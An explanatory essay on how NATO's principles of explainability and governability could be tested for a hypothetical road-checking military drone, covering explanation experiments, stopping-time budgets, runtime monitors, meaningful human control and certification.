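Most recent experiments suggest that the drone's heatmaps would fail the trial. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right three-quarters of the time. Written explanations increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

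Overall accuracy still improved by about three percentage points, because people followed more of the advice and most of it was correct. A trial that measured only overall accuracy would have passed these explanations, even though they hadn't helped anyone spot an error. The drone's trial therefore counts the two kinds of clip separately.

In the same experiment, more detail made participants somewhat less likely to reject wrong advice. Those who also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone rejected 35.8% of wrong advice, compared with 41.9% among the others. The extra detail affected people mainly when the two conclusions agreed, although agreement didn't make the advice any more likely to be right. A drone display that showed separate conclusions from a colour camera and a heat camera could have the same effect.

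Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern. Marusich works at the US Army's research laboratory, but the 320 participants were members of the public, who predicted people's incomes or students' grades. Written explanations in a neutral style made participants follow the AI more often but did not make their predictions more accurate. Much of the added agreement with the AI came from cases where it was wrong.

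*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanations helped in one of three studies. On verbal logic questions, people who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its errors. Those who also saw its written explanation corrected 47.5%, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. On visual puzzles, neither written explanations nor heatmaps improved accuracy over the AI's answer alone. In a study of 27 people, explanations made participants more confident but no more accurate.

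The difference probably depends on what people can check. A reader can compare each step of a written argument with the question. A heatmap shows which parts of the image the classifier used as evidence but not why, so the analyst still has to judge the object. Vehicle detection is closer to the visual puzzles than to the verbal questions, and even with the verbal questions, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

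None of these experiments used military analysts looking at drone video, and trained people might do better. But a project can't assume from these results that its explanations help, which is a good reason to run the trial before relying on those explanations.

### Understandable to whom, and how quickly?

What counts as "appropriately understandable" in NATO's principle could be different for everyone who deals with the drone.

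| Person | Time available | What they need to understand | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Ten seconds | Whether to believe a flag | Rejects more false alarms with the explanation |
| Convoy commander | A few minutes | How often a road reported clear is not | States the error rate correctly after a briefing |
| Developer | Days | Why the classifier misses some vehicles | Predicts which new pictures it will miss |
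| Investigator | Weeks | What caused one particular output | Finds a cause that testers have planted |

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB say the operator should understand both a result and the process that led to it, although they accept that current methods allow this only "to a certain level". They also want designers and developers to understand the system. On a less demanding reading, operators need only know when to trust the system, much as a driver can use brakes safely without knowing how they work.

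Baer and colleagues' experiment shows that predicting an AI's answers and understanding how it works are different abilities. Some participants predicted the answers accurately but described the wrong rule when asked how the AI worked. Accurate prediction might be enough for an analyst, but a developer who believed the wrong rule could spend weeks collecting the wrong training pictures.

Time also limits which explanations are practical. The map that Kuturin and colleagues chose after their tests took 12.4 seconds to produce, and occlusion took 44.9 seconds. The drone's requirement includes vehicles in view for only three seconds, so either map would arrive after the vehicle had gone. A faster computer would help, but a heatmap produced quickly enough for the analyst may be less faithful than a slower one produced for the investigator. More time doesn't guarantee better judgement. Mishra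 and colleagues made participants spend at least 20 seconds on each car, and the explanations still didn't help them reject wrong advice.

The people involved with a single drone need different kinds of transparency, just as operators of mine-hunting vehicles and satellites do. A single standard would therefore be either too slow for the analyst or too shallow for the investigator. Before the project can test the clause, it has to specify who needs the explanation, when, and for which decision.

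### The case for relying on performance instead

If the drone passes its reliability tests but its heatmaps fail the trial with analysts, there is a strong case for removing the heatmaps from the analyst's screen. They take time to read, may make false alarms more convincing, and don't reduce errors. The project could spend the money on more test flights.

The best evidence for this view comes from medicine. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, another American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Grad-CAM maps passed the randomisation check on both networks. The researchers then measured how strongly each map focused on the chest, and whether that measure helped identify wrong results.

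The focus of a network's heatmap added almost nothing to its confidence score as a sign of whether a finding was correct. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most focused maps reduced it only to 50.3%. At the original hospital, choosing by focus made the results slightly worse. A rule for reading the maps learned at one hospital could therefore mislead doctors at another. The researchers scored the maps by computer and did not ask doctors to read them, so a radiologist might have noticed more. They conclude that hospitals should base monitoring on confidence instead of heatmaps.

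HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's submarine scenario can support the same conclusion, although they use it to promote explanations. The officer first learns of the problem from the low confidence scores, which are 28% for the leading civilian ship type and 20% for the leading military one. The heatmap then draws attention to the harpoon, but the officer identifies it by zooming in, so a confidence warning and a good zoom might have been enough without the heatmap.

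Performance tests have a weakness too, because a model can pass them for the wrong reason. One of Kuturin and colleagues' detectors scored 0.9999 out of 1 on photographs it had never seen. Its score fell to 0.7254 when they saved the fake photographs in the same file format as the real ones, because it had mostly learned to recognise the format. They discovered this by changing the format and testing again rather than by studying heatmaps, so the case supports varied tests more than it supports explanations.

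Accountability gives a stronger reason to keep explanations. Kuturin and colleagues point out that nobody can appeal against a verdict given without reasons. American lenders that refuse someone a loan must state their main reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that these must accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. If soldiers stopped or attacked a civilian lorry partly because of a flag, the driver's family would want to know why the system flagged this lorry and why a person believed it, which they could not learn from a 4% miss rate or a low false-alarm rate. An explanation that only sounded plausible would be worse than none, since it could shift the blame to the wrong person. For accountability, an explanation's fidelity to the model matters more than whether it helps an analyst in ten seconds.

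Accident investigators have a similar need. After an ambush, the test results would show that the army had accepted some misses, but not whether this miss was bad luck or the first sign of a fault that would recur. If the archive still held the video and the exact classifier, investigators could rerun the classifier on the video, changing one thing at a time, such as a shadow or the brightness. The classifier's score would also help, because a score just below the threshold suggests that it nearly detected the vehicle, while a very low one suggests that it found no sign of one.

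These replies justify good records and the ability to explain an output afterwards. They don't justify putting a heatmap in front of every analyst. A project could defend that division as "appropriately understandable", provided that it tests the investigators too. The testers could secretly train a copy of the classifier to ignore any vehicle next to a white road marking, then give investigators the archive and one missed lorry. The requirement might read:

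> Given the stored records of one missed vehicle, investigators who did not develop the classifier shall identify the planted cause within ten working days. They shall demonstrate it by changing only that feature of the video and showing that the classifier then flags the vehicle.

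## Testing governability

Governability is about whether people can prevent or stop a failure while the drone is still in the air. NATO's principle combines four demands, and a system could meet some while failing others. The tests in the table are illustrative.

| Demand | Possible test for the drone |
|---|---|
| The system keeps to its intended function | Follow mode never starts without an order and stays on the chosen vehicle |
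| People can interact with it appropriately | Operators doing their normal work respond correctly in the time available |
| People or software can detect unintended consequences | A monitor notices staged faults without raising too many false alarms |
| People or software can disengage or deactivate it | The drone turns back before it crosses a no-fly boundary |

These demands cover the follow mode as well as the classifier. In its plan for autonomous systems, NATO applies all six principles to systems that use AI to act autonomously and gives the Board a role in implementing them.

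### Keeping to the intended function

Testers first need a list of what the system is supposed to do. In follow mode, when the analyst selects a flagged vehicle, the system should keep it in view until the analyst presses stop, the time limit expires or the drone reaches the edge of its permitted area. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, recommends limits of this kind. Its draft requirements would let trained people restrict a system by time, place and permitted action. Developers can write these limits as ordinary software, so a reviewer can read the code and testers can try to break each limit in simulation.

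Staying on the chosen vehicle is harder to guarantee because it depends on learned image recognition. If two similar lorries pass each other, the drone may switch to the wrong one. Testers could stage this in varied light and traffic. If the drone kept to the right lorry in all of 299 independent passes, they would have 95% confidence that it switches in at most 1% of such passes.

People can also break this part of the principle, since NATO's wording covers how they use a system. An army that used the road-check drone to choose artillery targets would violate it even if the drone worked perfectly. No test before deployment can rule that out, but an auditor could compare the flight logs with the drone's stated purpose.

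### A time budget for stopping the drone

Suppose the drone is following a lorry at 20 metres a second towards a border that the drone may not cross. The operator, who in this example is also the analyst, has to stop the drone. Five things must happen before it reaches the border.

| Step | Time | Distance left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects that the drone is heading for the boundary | 2 s | 240 m |
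| An alert appears on the operator's screen | 1 s | 220 m |
| The operator notices it, understands it and presses stop | 6 s | 100 m |
| The order reaches the drone | 1 s | 80 m |
| The drone turns | 4 s | 0 m |

The total is 2 + 1 + 6 + 1 + 4 = 14 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the detection software therefore has to start its check at least 14 × 20 = 280 metres from the boundary.

This margin is slightly generous, because it is calculated as if the drone flew straight ahead during the turn. In a smooth right-angle turn lasting four seconds, the drone would get only about 51 metres closer to the boundary, not 80. The remaining 29 metres can cover small errors in the drone's position, but wind can use up far more. With a tailwind of 10 metres a second, the same drone covers 30 metres of ground a second and needs a margin of 420 metres. Where only 200 metres are available, a drone in follow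 mode would have to slow to about 14 metres a second.

The operator's six seconds must not be an average. Suppose operators take 4.5 seconds on average, but one in five takes more than six. Most stops would succeed, and the average would look comfortable, yet the drone could cross the border in a fifth of cases. The requirement should therefore limit how often the whole sequence fails:

> When follow mode leads the drone towards a no-fly boundary at a ground speed of up to 20 metres a second, the system shall begin its check at least 280 metres from it, and the drone shall turn back without crossing in at least 95% of cases. An independent team shall show this with 95% confidence, using operators who are doing their normal work and do not know when the test will happen.

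By the usual sample-size rule, 59 independent trials without a crossing would be enough.

NATO's wording also allows the drone to turn by itself if it has received no order by the time it is 80 metres from the boundary. This automatic turn would take no time away from the operator, because any later order would come too late.

Disengagement and deactivation, NATO's two examples of stopping a system, need separate tests. Disengaging a drone's follow mode leaves it flying under another form of control, but deactivating the whole drone in the air makes it fall, so testers should normally test deactivation on the ground.

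### Lost links and fallback states

The time budget holds only if the operator's order reaches the system. Boardman and McNeish point out that an enemy or the surroundings may block communications, and then nobody can supervise the system in real time.

Suppose the drone should receive a signal from the ground every half second and treats the link as lost after three seconds of silence. In the worst case, the link fails just before the operator's order arrives, when the drone is 80 metres from the border. By the time the drone registers the loss, it has 20 metres left and needs 80 to turn, so it ends up 60 metres over the border. The team could widen the margin to 340 metres, or solve the problem without the extra distance by using an automatic turn that relies only on the drone's own position and a stored map.

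The drone also needs a *fallback state*, which is what it does when it can't continue normally. Every fallback has its own dangers, so testers should cut the link where those dangers are greatest.

| Fallback | What could go wrong | Where to cut the link |
|---|---|---|
| Circle over the same spot | The battery runs out | When the charge is at the lowest level allowed in flight |
| Fly back to base | The direct route crosses a no-fly area | Where a boundary lies between the drone and its base |
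| Land immediately | The drone comes down on people or traffic | Over a busy road |

Testers should then restore the link. The drone shouldn't resume following until the operator gives a new order, because the vehicle now in view may not be the same lorry.

A fallback can also help an enemy. If jamming always sends the drone home, someone preparing an ambush can jam the link to get rid of it. The drone would be behaving as designed, but the convoy would lose its protection. A test of the whole road check should therefore confirm that the analyst reports the rest of the road as unchecked rather than clear.

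### Runtime monitors and false alarms

The software that checks for the boundary is a *runtime monitor*, a separate function that checks a system in use and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback. This monitor only has to compare the drone's position and course with a map. A monitor for problems that are harder to detect, such as follow mode switching to the wrong lorry, will make more mistakes.

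Two numbers describe those mistakes. The *hit rate* is the share of real anomalies for which the monitor raises an alarm. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal cases for which it does so. Suppose each case is ten seconds of flight, one case in 1,000 contains an anomaly, and the monitor has a 95% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. In 100,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Anomalies | Normal cases | Total |
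|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Alarms | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5%, are real. In general, if b is the share of cases with an anomaly, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

When b is very small, even a low false-alarm rate produces more alarms than the anomalies do.

An operator working an eight-hour shift with this monitor would get about 60 alarms, fewer than three of them real. Checking each one takes attention away from the video, so the operator will probably start to answer more slowly or dismiss alarms without looking. If operators act on only half the real alarms in time, they will stop only 47.5% of anomalies, even though the monitor detects 95%. The boundary alert also becomes less effective if it appears on the same screen and sounds the same.

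Trust helps explain this behaviour. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, note that past research links trust to *reliance* and *compliance*. In studies of alarms, compliance usually means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on while it is silent. False alarms mostly weaken compliance. A monitor that is rarely wrong can encourage *over-reliance*, in which the operator stops looking for trouble because the monitor hasn't reported any.

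To make half the alarms real, the team would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%. One way is to require two positive checks in a row. If the errors in the two checks were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.04% and the hit rate to about 90%, and 69% of alarms would be real. But errors in consecutive checks are rarely independent, since glare that causes an error in one check will probably cause another two seconds later. If the second check added two seconds to the boundary sequence, the margin would also grow from 280 to 320 metres.

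Testing the hit rate is difficult because real anomalies are rare. The team would need to fly the drone for about 164 hours to encounter 59 of them. It can stage faults instead, for example by feeding the drone a false position or swapping the lorry it is following. But people can stage only the faults they have thought of, while the principle covers "unintended consequences" in general. The test report should list the staged faults so that nobody takes a high hit rate as evidence about faults that weren't staged.

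### Putting the operator in the test

Many military systems depend on a person to correct the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check whether people do so, according to Helmer and colleagues. They add that evaluators often ignore the opposite mistake, in which a person overrules a machine that was right. The drone's operator would make this mistake by stopping it from legitimately following a suspicious lorry and losing sight of the lorry. Simulated operators can't replace real ones in tests yet, because no validated model predicts how people will behave with such systems.

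The screen and controls need testing for the same reason. The United Nations' disarmament research institute describes the interface of an autonomous weapon as what allows operators to monitor, override or deactivate it (UNIDIR, 2022). The unarmed drone's operator relies on its interface in the same way. A stop button two menus deep could pass every technical test and still take the operator all six seconds to reach.

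A takeover trial for the drone could work like this:

1. Recruit 59 trained operators and test each of them once, because after one surprise they would expect another.
2. Give each a three-hour simulated shift with the usual video, radio calls and reports.
3. Include false alarms at the rate expected in service. With the monitor described above, a shift would contain about 23 alarms, one of them real.
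4. Make the real alarm a boundary alert at a random moment, and record whether the operator's order arrives in time.
5. Count unnecessary stops too, so that an operator can't do well by stopping the drone at every alarm.

Without the false alarms, operators would learn that every alert mattered and respond faster than they would in service. Eye tracking, which Helmer and colleagues mention as one way to measure attention, could show whether an operator who failed to respond in time never saw the alert or saw it and hesitated. A clearer alert might fix the first problem, and better training the second.

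To measure over-reliance, the team should give another group the same shift but keep the monitor silent when an anomaly occurs. Suppose the monitor's hit rate is 95%, and operators act in time on 80% of real alarms but notice only 10% of the anomalies the monitor misses. Together they would stop 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 77%, of anomalies, so a project that reported only the monitor's hit rate would overstate how many are stopped.

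The 10% figure is invented, but people can over-rely on AI even without great time pressure. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people followed most of the AI's wrong advice even though they had to take their time. They were judging prices, not taking control of a moving machine, so the result can't supply a number for the drone. It is still a reason not to assume that an operator who has time to intervene will do so.

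Smaller trials can reveal problems while the design is still easy to change. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), eight soldiers worked with an unarmed, dog-shaped robot in virtual reality, walking on a treadmill through an imaginary town after an explosion in a block of flats. Some said they felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. Several considered human control important but didn't want to approve many of the robot's actions one by one. In response, the researchers added a requirement to limit communication between soldiers and robots. They wanted feedback on an early concept rather than response times, and eight people would be too few to show that operators usually take over in time.

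Even 59 operators are too few to demonstrate very high reliability. To show that at least 99% of operators respond in time, the team would need to test 299 of them without a failure, far more than it could realistically recruit. But it can run the drone's automatic turn thousands of times in simulation and confirm the results with real flights. If the consequences of crossing the border are serious enough to require 99% reliability, most of the evidence has to come from tests of the automatic turn.

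### NATO's research on meaningful human control

The off-switch is supposed to provide what is usually called *meaningful human control*, although governments haven't agreed on a definition. Van Diggelen and colleagues define it as people making all the moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values such as safety or privacy. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that people made earlier. The no-fly boundary, drawn before the flight, is an example of this *prior control*, while pressing stop is *real-time control*. The person who draws the boundary has time to think but doesn't know what will happen on the day. The operator has only six seconds to respond, but can see what is happening.

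NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), which brings together defence researchers from the Allies, published the proceedings of a workshop on the subject in 2023. Van Diggelen was one of the workshop's chairs, and the chapter on human-machine teams, from the same year, proposes three measures:

- *Experienced control* is how much control people feel they have, which researchers can assess with questionnaires and interviews.
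- *Moral ability* is whether the decision-maker had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation.
- *Values evaluation* is whether the team's behaviour matched its members' values, for example by asking them afterwards if its decisions were ethically appropriate.

Only moral ability can be tested on something close to a pass-or-fail basis, because testers can compare the time an operator needed with the time available. The other two depend on opinions, which can mislead. An operator may feel in control throughout a quiet flight and still respond too late when an alert comes. People may also judge the same decision more kindly if they know it ended well than if they know an accident followed.

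A NATO research team divided human control into six dimensions. A later STO task group, HFM-330, used these to draft example requirements, which Boardman and McNeish present. Each requirement has a placeholder in square brackets, such as "[sufficient time]", for the project to fill in. The tests in the last column are illustrative.

| Dimension | What the draft leaves open | Possible test for the drone |
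|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How much choice is sufficient | Operators can turn, climb or fly manually, not only stop |
| Ability to change the system's behaviour | Which functions are sufficient | Each order takes effect within one second |
| Time to decide and act | How much time is sufficient | Operators press stop within six seconds |
| Understanding the situation | How accurate it must be | Freeze the simulation and ask how far away the boundary is |
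| Understanding the system | How accurate it must be | Freeze it and ask which mode the drone is in |
| Predicting the system's behaviour | How accurate it must be | Ask what the drone will do if the link fails |

The draft is more useful to a tester than NATO's phrase "appropriate human-machine interaction" because it lists six things to look for. But "[sufficient time]" is as untestable as "appropriate" until somebody replaces it with a number. Boardman and McNeish leave that to each project's analysis and expect most of the acceptance tests to involve real users, in the field or in simulation. They also stress that the dimensions are matters of degree. An operator might have plenty of time but a poor understanding of the drone, and the draft gives no rule for deciding whether the extra time makes up for the poor understanding. Setting a separate threshold for each dimension would prevent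 a high score on one from offsetting a low score on another.

The task group's final report is NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, dated December 2025. The STO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). The report includes a section on how human control relates to NATO's principles and presents 17 methods for ensuring it. The methods range from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for organisations, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. The task group concluded that no single solution works everywhere and that human control needs attention throughout a system's life.

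A project can choose from those methods, but the group's draft requirements don't set a pass mark. The summary of the STO symposium where Boardman and McNeish presented their paper also called for researchers to develop "robust evaluation metrics" for human control. Some judgement may be unavoidable. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of an unmanned vessel that attacks any contact it classifies as a threat. Whether it is carrying out a human decision or making its own depends on how much freedom it has to interpret the order, and they leave that question to experts.

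### A working switch that nobody uses in time

Showing that a stop button works doesn't show that anyone will press it in time. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations call this danger *nominal human control*. Boardman and McNeish explain that the person is in the system mainly to satisfy a policy, without enough time, understanding or power to change what happens. That person may also take the blame. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that suddenly hands a difficult situation to its driver, who never had a real chance to avoid the crash. If the drone's alert appeared 100 metres from the border, the operator would have five seconds before the drone crossed it, and the turn alone would take four. The flight log would still show that the operator received a warning and failed to act.

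One reply is to make the takeover trial a condition of passing. The team would then have to show that operators stop the drone in time, and the system would fail if the alert came too late, even if the button worked well. This answers much of the objection but not all of it, because participants know they are in a trial and may concentrate harder than an operator near the end of a week of uneventful flights.

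Another reply is to rely less on the operator and more on prior control. Boardman and McNeish accept that this may be the only feasible option when communications fail, events move too fast, or one person has too many systems to supervise. The Dutch-made Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that shoots down missiles, is already used this way. Van Diggelen and colleagues report that navies use its autonomous mode only against fast incoming missiles in open waters, where targets are clear and falling debris does less harm. The important human decision is where to switch the mode on. But a boundary set in advance may be out of date within hours. If a field hospital moved to the other side of the road, the drone would stay within the old boundary and still fly over the new site.

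Some researchers think human control can remain real as AI improves. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, argues in a chapter for a NATO science series that meaningful oversight is both achievable and necessary, according to Hertie School's *Human-centred control of AI is both possible and necessary* (2026). Even if that is true in general, it may be false for a particular drone, given its alarm rate and margin, so the project has to produce evidence for its own system.

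The army also has to keep testing operators' control, because it may change with experience. Van Diggelen and colleagues expect people to become better at predicting a system as they gain experience with it, which could improve their control. Experience could also weaken it, because operators may pay less attention to a drone that has behaved well for a year. The army could check this by staging unannounced boundary alerts during ordinary flights, with the drone well away from any real border. If operators regularly took longer than six seconds to respond, the army would have to widen the 280-metre margin, reduce the drone's speed or stop relying on the operator for that task.

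## What a certificate attests

Suppose another Ally's army is considering buying the road-check drone. About 30% of the army's convoys set out at dusk. The classifier misses 2% of vehicles in daylight and 20% at dusk, but nobody has measured the dusk figure yet. The army took no part in developing the drone, so at first it has to judge the drone from the documents the seller provides.

Each of those documents would justify a different conclusion. They might include a self-assessment, a certificate for the developer's management process, a certificate for the drone itself, or an *assurance case*. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

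| Evidence | Who checks | What the army may believe | Would it reveal the dusk problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The project's own team | The team has considered the questions | Only if the team has already found it |
| Process certificate | An outside auditor of the company | The company has a system for managing AI risks | Not necessarily, even if the company knows |
| Product certificate | An outside tester | One version met stated limits in stated conditions | Only if the tests cover dusk and report it separately |
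| Assurance case for one use | A reviewer who knows the use | The evidence supports this use | Yes, if the reviewer compares the tests with the army's flights |

### Passing without a dusk test

The drone's developers could complete a self-assessment honestly without finding the problem. They tested the classifier on the real drone, over hundreds of vehicles, so they would answer yes to a question about operational testing. They would list daylight as the operating envelope, which would give the army something to ask about, but no outsider has checked even the daylight results.

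A process certificate adds an outside review of how an organization manages its AI. The main civilian example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management published in December 2023. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, a certified company must name the people responsible for its AI, assess the risks, record its decisions, and monitor its systems' performance so that it can act when something goes wrong. Certified companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google Cloud, though some certificates cover only part of a company's AI operations. CEPA points out that a certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

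An auditor visiting the drone's developers might find "Performance may fall in poor light" in their list of risks, with a moderate rating, an engineer responsible for it and dusk flights scheduled for next year. This entry is evidence that the company has a working process for managing risks, so the company could receive its certificate while the classifier still misses one in five vehicles at dusk.

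Private certification bodies, not ISO, audit companies. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for these bodies, and national accreditation services check them. In January 2026 the UK's accreditation service accredited the British Standards Institution, the first body it had approved to issue these certificates. This oversight makes it harder for a careless certification body to sell worthless certificates. But the certification body checks the company's management, while the company checks the classifier and is the only one of the three that has to run it.

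### Certifying the product

For a product certificate, an outside tester would also run the classifier. The certificate might attest that version 3 misses at most 4% of vehicles in daylight, with 95% confidence. The army could rely on that for daylight flights, but the certificate wouldn't cover dusk.

A certificate with a wider scope could be more misleading. Suppose it covered both daylight and dusk, but only 5% of the test vehicles appeared at dusk. The average miss rate would be 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%, so the classifier could pass a test against the 4% limit if the test were large enough. If 30% of the vehicles the army needs to find appear at dusk, the miss rate in the field would be 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%. If the certificate gave the miss rate for each condition, the army could calculate the 7.4% itself.

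### Aviation's attempt to do both

Aviation regulators already certify products, and they are now deciding what evidence to demand for learned components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach *learning assurance*. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe its main objectives. Developers must:

- show that their data suit the intended operating conditions, without critical gaps
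- measure performance on independent data that reflect those conditions
- put a numerical bound on how well the model will do on new data
- show that converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer doesn't make it worse

If the drone's operating envelope included dusk, developers with no dusk footage would fail the data objective. Once they collected some, the performance results would show the misses at dusk. Learning assurance could therefore catch a problem that wouldn't prevent a developer from getting a management certificate, although applicants still define their own performance measures.

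Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing ARP6983/ED-324, which is supposed to give American and European regulators a common method. EUROCAE's consultation notice, *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), calls it a "Process Standard", but the draft also requires evidence about the product. In its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the two bodies' joint committee equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds.

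According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries that the draft still focuses too much on development and too little on the deployed model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how fully the data cover the valid inputs, and then to show that the deployed system meets those requirements.

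The FAA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace have already agreed on what evidence would be acceptable for one small neural network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins deliberately chose a function that has little effect on safety because the pilot can ignore the advice. Aviation ranks functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. The altitude adviser is at level D, and the first issue of the joint standard will not cover functions above level C. That issue also excludes information security and human factors, so for the drone it would not address enemy camouflage or analysts who trust the classifier too much.

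Neither the European rules nor the joint standard is final. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and the third issue of its technical guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The joint committee, which began work in 2019, received about 1,800 comments in one ballot and planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. For now, manufacturers have to agree on much of the evidence with regulators case by case.

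### An assurance case for one use

An assurance case starts from what the buyer wants to do. Richard and colleagues divide it into claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence relevant to those claims, and an argument for why the evidence supports them. The argument is easy to neglect. A project can have a reasonable claim and a carefully run test but no good reason to think the test results apply to the system in use.

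The army's main claim might be that the drone is safe enough for checking roads before convoys leave, by day and at dusk. According to Richard and colleagues, test evidence supports such a claim only as far as the system tested, the test conditions, the points sampled and the measures used correspond to real operations. A reviewer could compare them one by one:

| | In the seller's tests | In the army's use | Match? |
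|---|---|---|---|
| System | Version 3, on the standard drone | The same | Yes |
| Conditions | Daylight | Daylight and dusk | No |
| Points sampled | Farm roads in three regions | Farm roads in a fourth | Probably |
| Measure | Share of vehicles missed | The same | Yes |

The comparison reveals the gap before anyone flies the drone, so the army can restrict the claim to daylight or order a dusk test. Even a test with 20 vehicles would help. If the army parked them at dusk, under varied conditions so that the results were independent, the classifier would miss three or more about 79% of the time, while a classifier that just met the 4% limit would do so only about 4% of the time.

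If the seller replies that the misses don't matter because the analyst watches the whole video anyway, the reviewer can ask for evidence of that. EASA makes a similar distinction for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently checks its output, but it does if people rely on that output in safety-related work without such a check. An analyst who looks mainly at flagged images isn't checking the output independently.

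An assurance case can also include the other kinds of document. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Department of Defense, uses claims to organise evidence, from the origin of training data to cybersecurity test reports. The drone's process certificate could support a claim that the developer will report new faults, and its product certificate could support the claim about daylight, but neither would support the claim about dusk.

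However, the result depends heavily on the reviewer. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on discussions with people who might have to use assurance cases for certification. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case, but objective criteria are hard to find and guidelines differ. Reviewers need to know both safety engineering and data science. Suppliers may also want to protect trade secrets, and one solution is to seal part of the case so that a buyer sees the supplier's claim but not the details behind it. For the drone, a sealed section could hide the fact that every training picture showed vehicles on roads.

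### JSP 936 in Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, contains the most detailed public rules of this kind from any Ally discussed here. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, so JSP 936 is mainly a process standard, and the ministry doesn't publish a list of acceptable systems.

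Unlike a pure management standard, it requires each project to set performance targets for its AI components and demonstrate that they meet them, with a level of confidence that suits the risk of failure. Teams must also keep separate data for independent verification, show that the AI behaves safely outside its operating envelope, and monitor whether it stays inside. If the drone's approved envelope covered only daylight, a British unit that regularly flew it at dusk without noticing that this was outside the envelope would be breaking the rules, even if all the drone's development documents were in order.

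JSP 936 does not set the targets. When AI replaces human work, a team may be able to argue that the risk only has to be no higher than before. In the earlier example, analysts without the classifier missed 8% of vehicles, so the team could propose 8% as the limit instead of 4%. The army's 7.4% average would then pass, despite the 20% miss rate at dusk. A second target for dusk would prevent this.

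Who can approve a use of AI depends on the remaining ethical risk. Individual defence organisations can approve uses with minor or moderate risk, but the most serious cases go to one of the ministry's most senior officials or, exceptionally, to ministers. The ministry says the document is in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", because the ministry was still developing many of the supporting tools. A team that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

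The Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee this work in 17 defence organisations, have since produced their first assurance statements, according to their 2025 report. More than half of the organisations have introduced training and guidance on AI ethics, and the ministry has developed a toolkit for assessing ethical risks. Several organisations have adapted the central assurance framework to their own work, although a minority reported that they weren't yet using AI.

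The UK Ministry of Defence also identifies a shortage of qualified people as the greatest challenge, and every officer's statement treated access to them as crucial. Turning the policy into guidance for particular uses is "an ongoing task". The ministry's report is meant to assess the maturity of organisations, and it contains no test results for individual systems or counts of the systems that officials approved, changed or rejected. It shows that Britain has built much of the process, but not whether any particular system works.

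### The case for a process standard, and the case against

NATO also asked its Board for a process standard, which has the advantage of covering projects as different as a vehicle detector and a translation tool. The critic replies that it can cover both only by leaving out what makes each one good or bad. A supporter can answer that the standard doesn't need to contain pass marks if it requires each project to set its own, as JSP 936 does.

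A process certificate also stays valid when the model changes. If the drone's developers retrain the classifier every month, a product certificate would require twelve rounds of testing a year, while their process certificate would remain valid throughout, even if an update made the classifier much worse. This continued validity helps a buyer only if the process includes testing each new version and withholding any that fails.

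Speed is a weaker argument for process standards than it seems. Allies can probably agree sooner on requiring every project to test its system than on an acceptable miss rate. But the aviation committee has worked on its standard for seven years, and a process standard also takes time to apply. CEPA expects small companies that need to satisfy both ISO/IEC 42001 and the new European standards to struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors.

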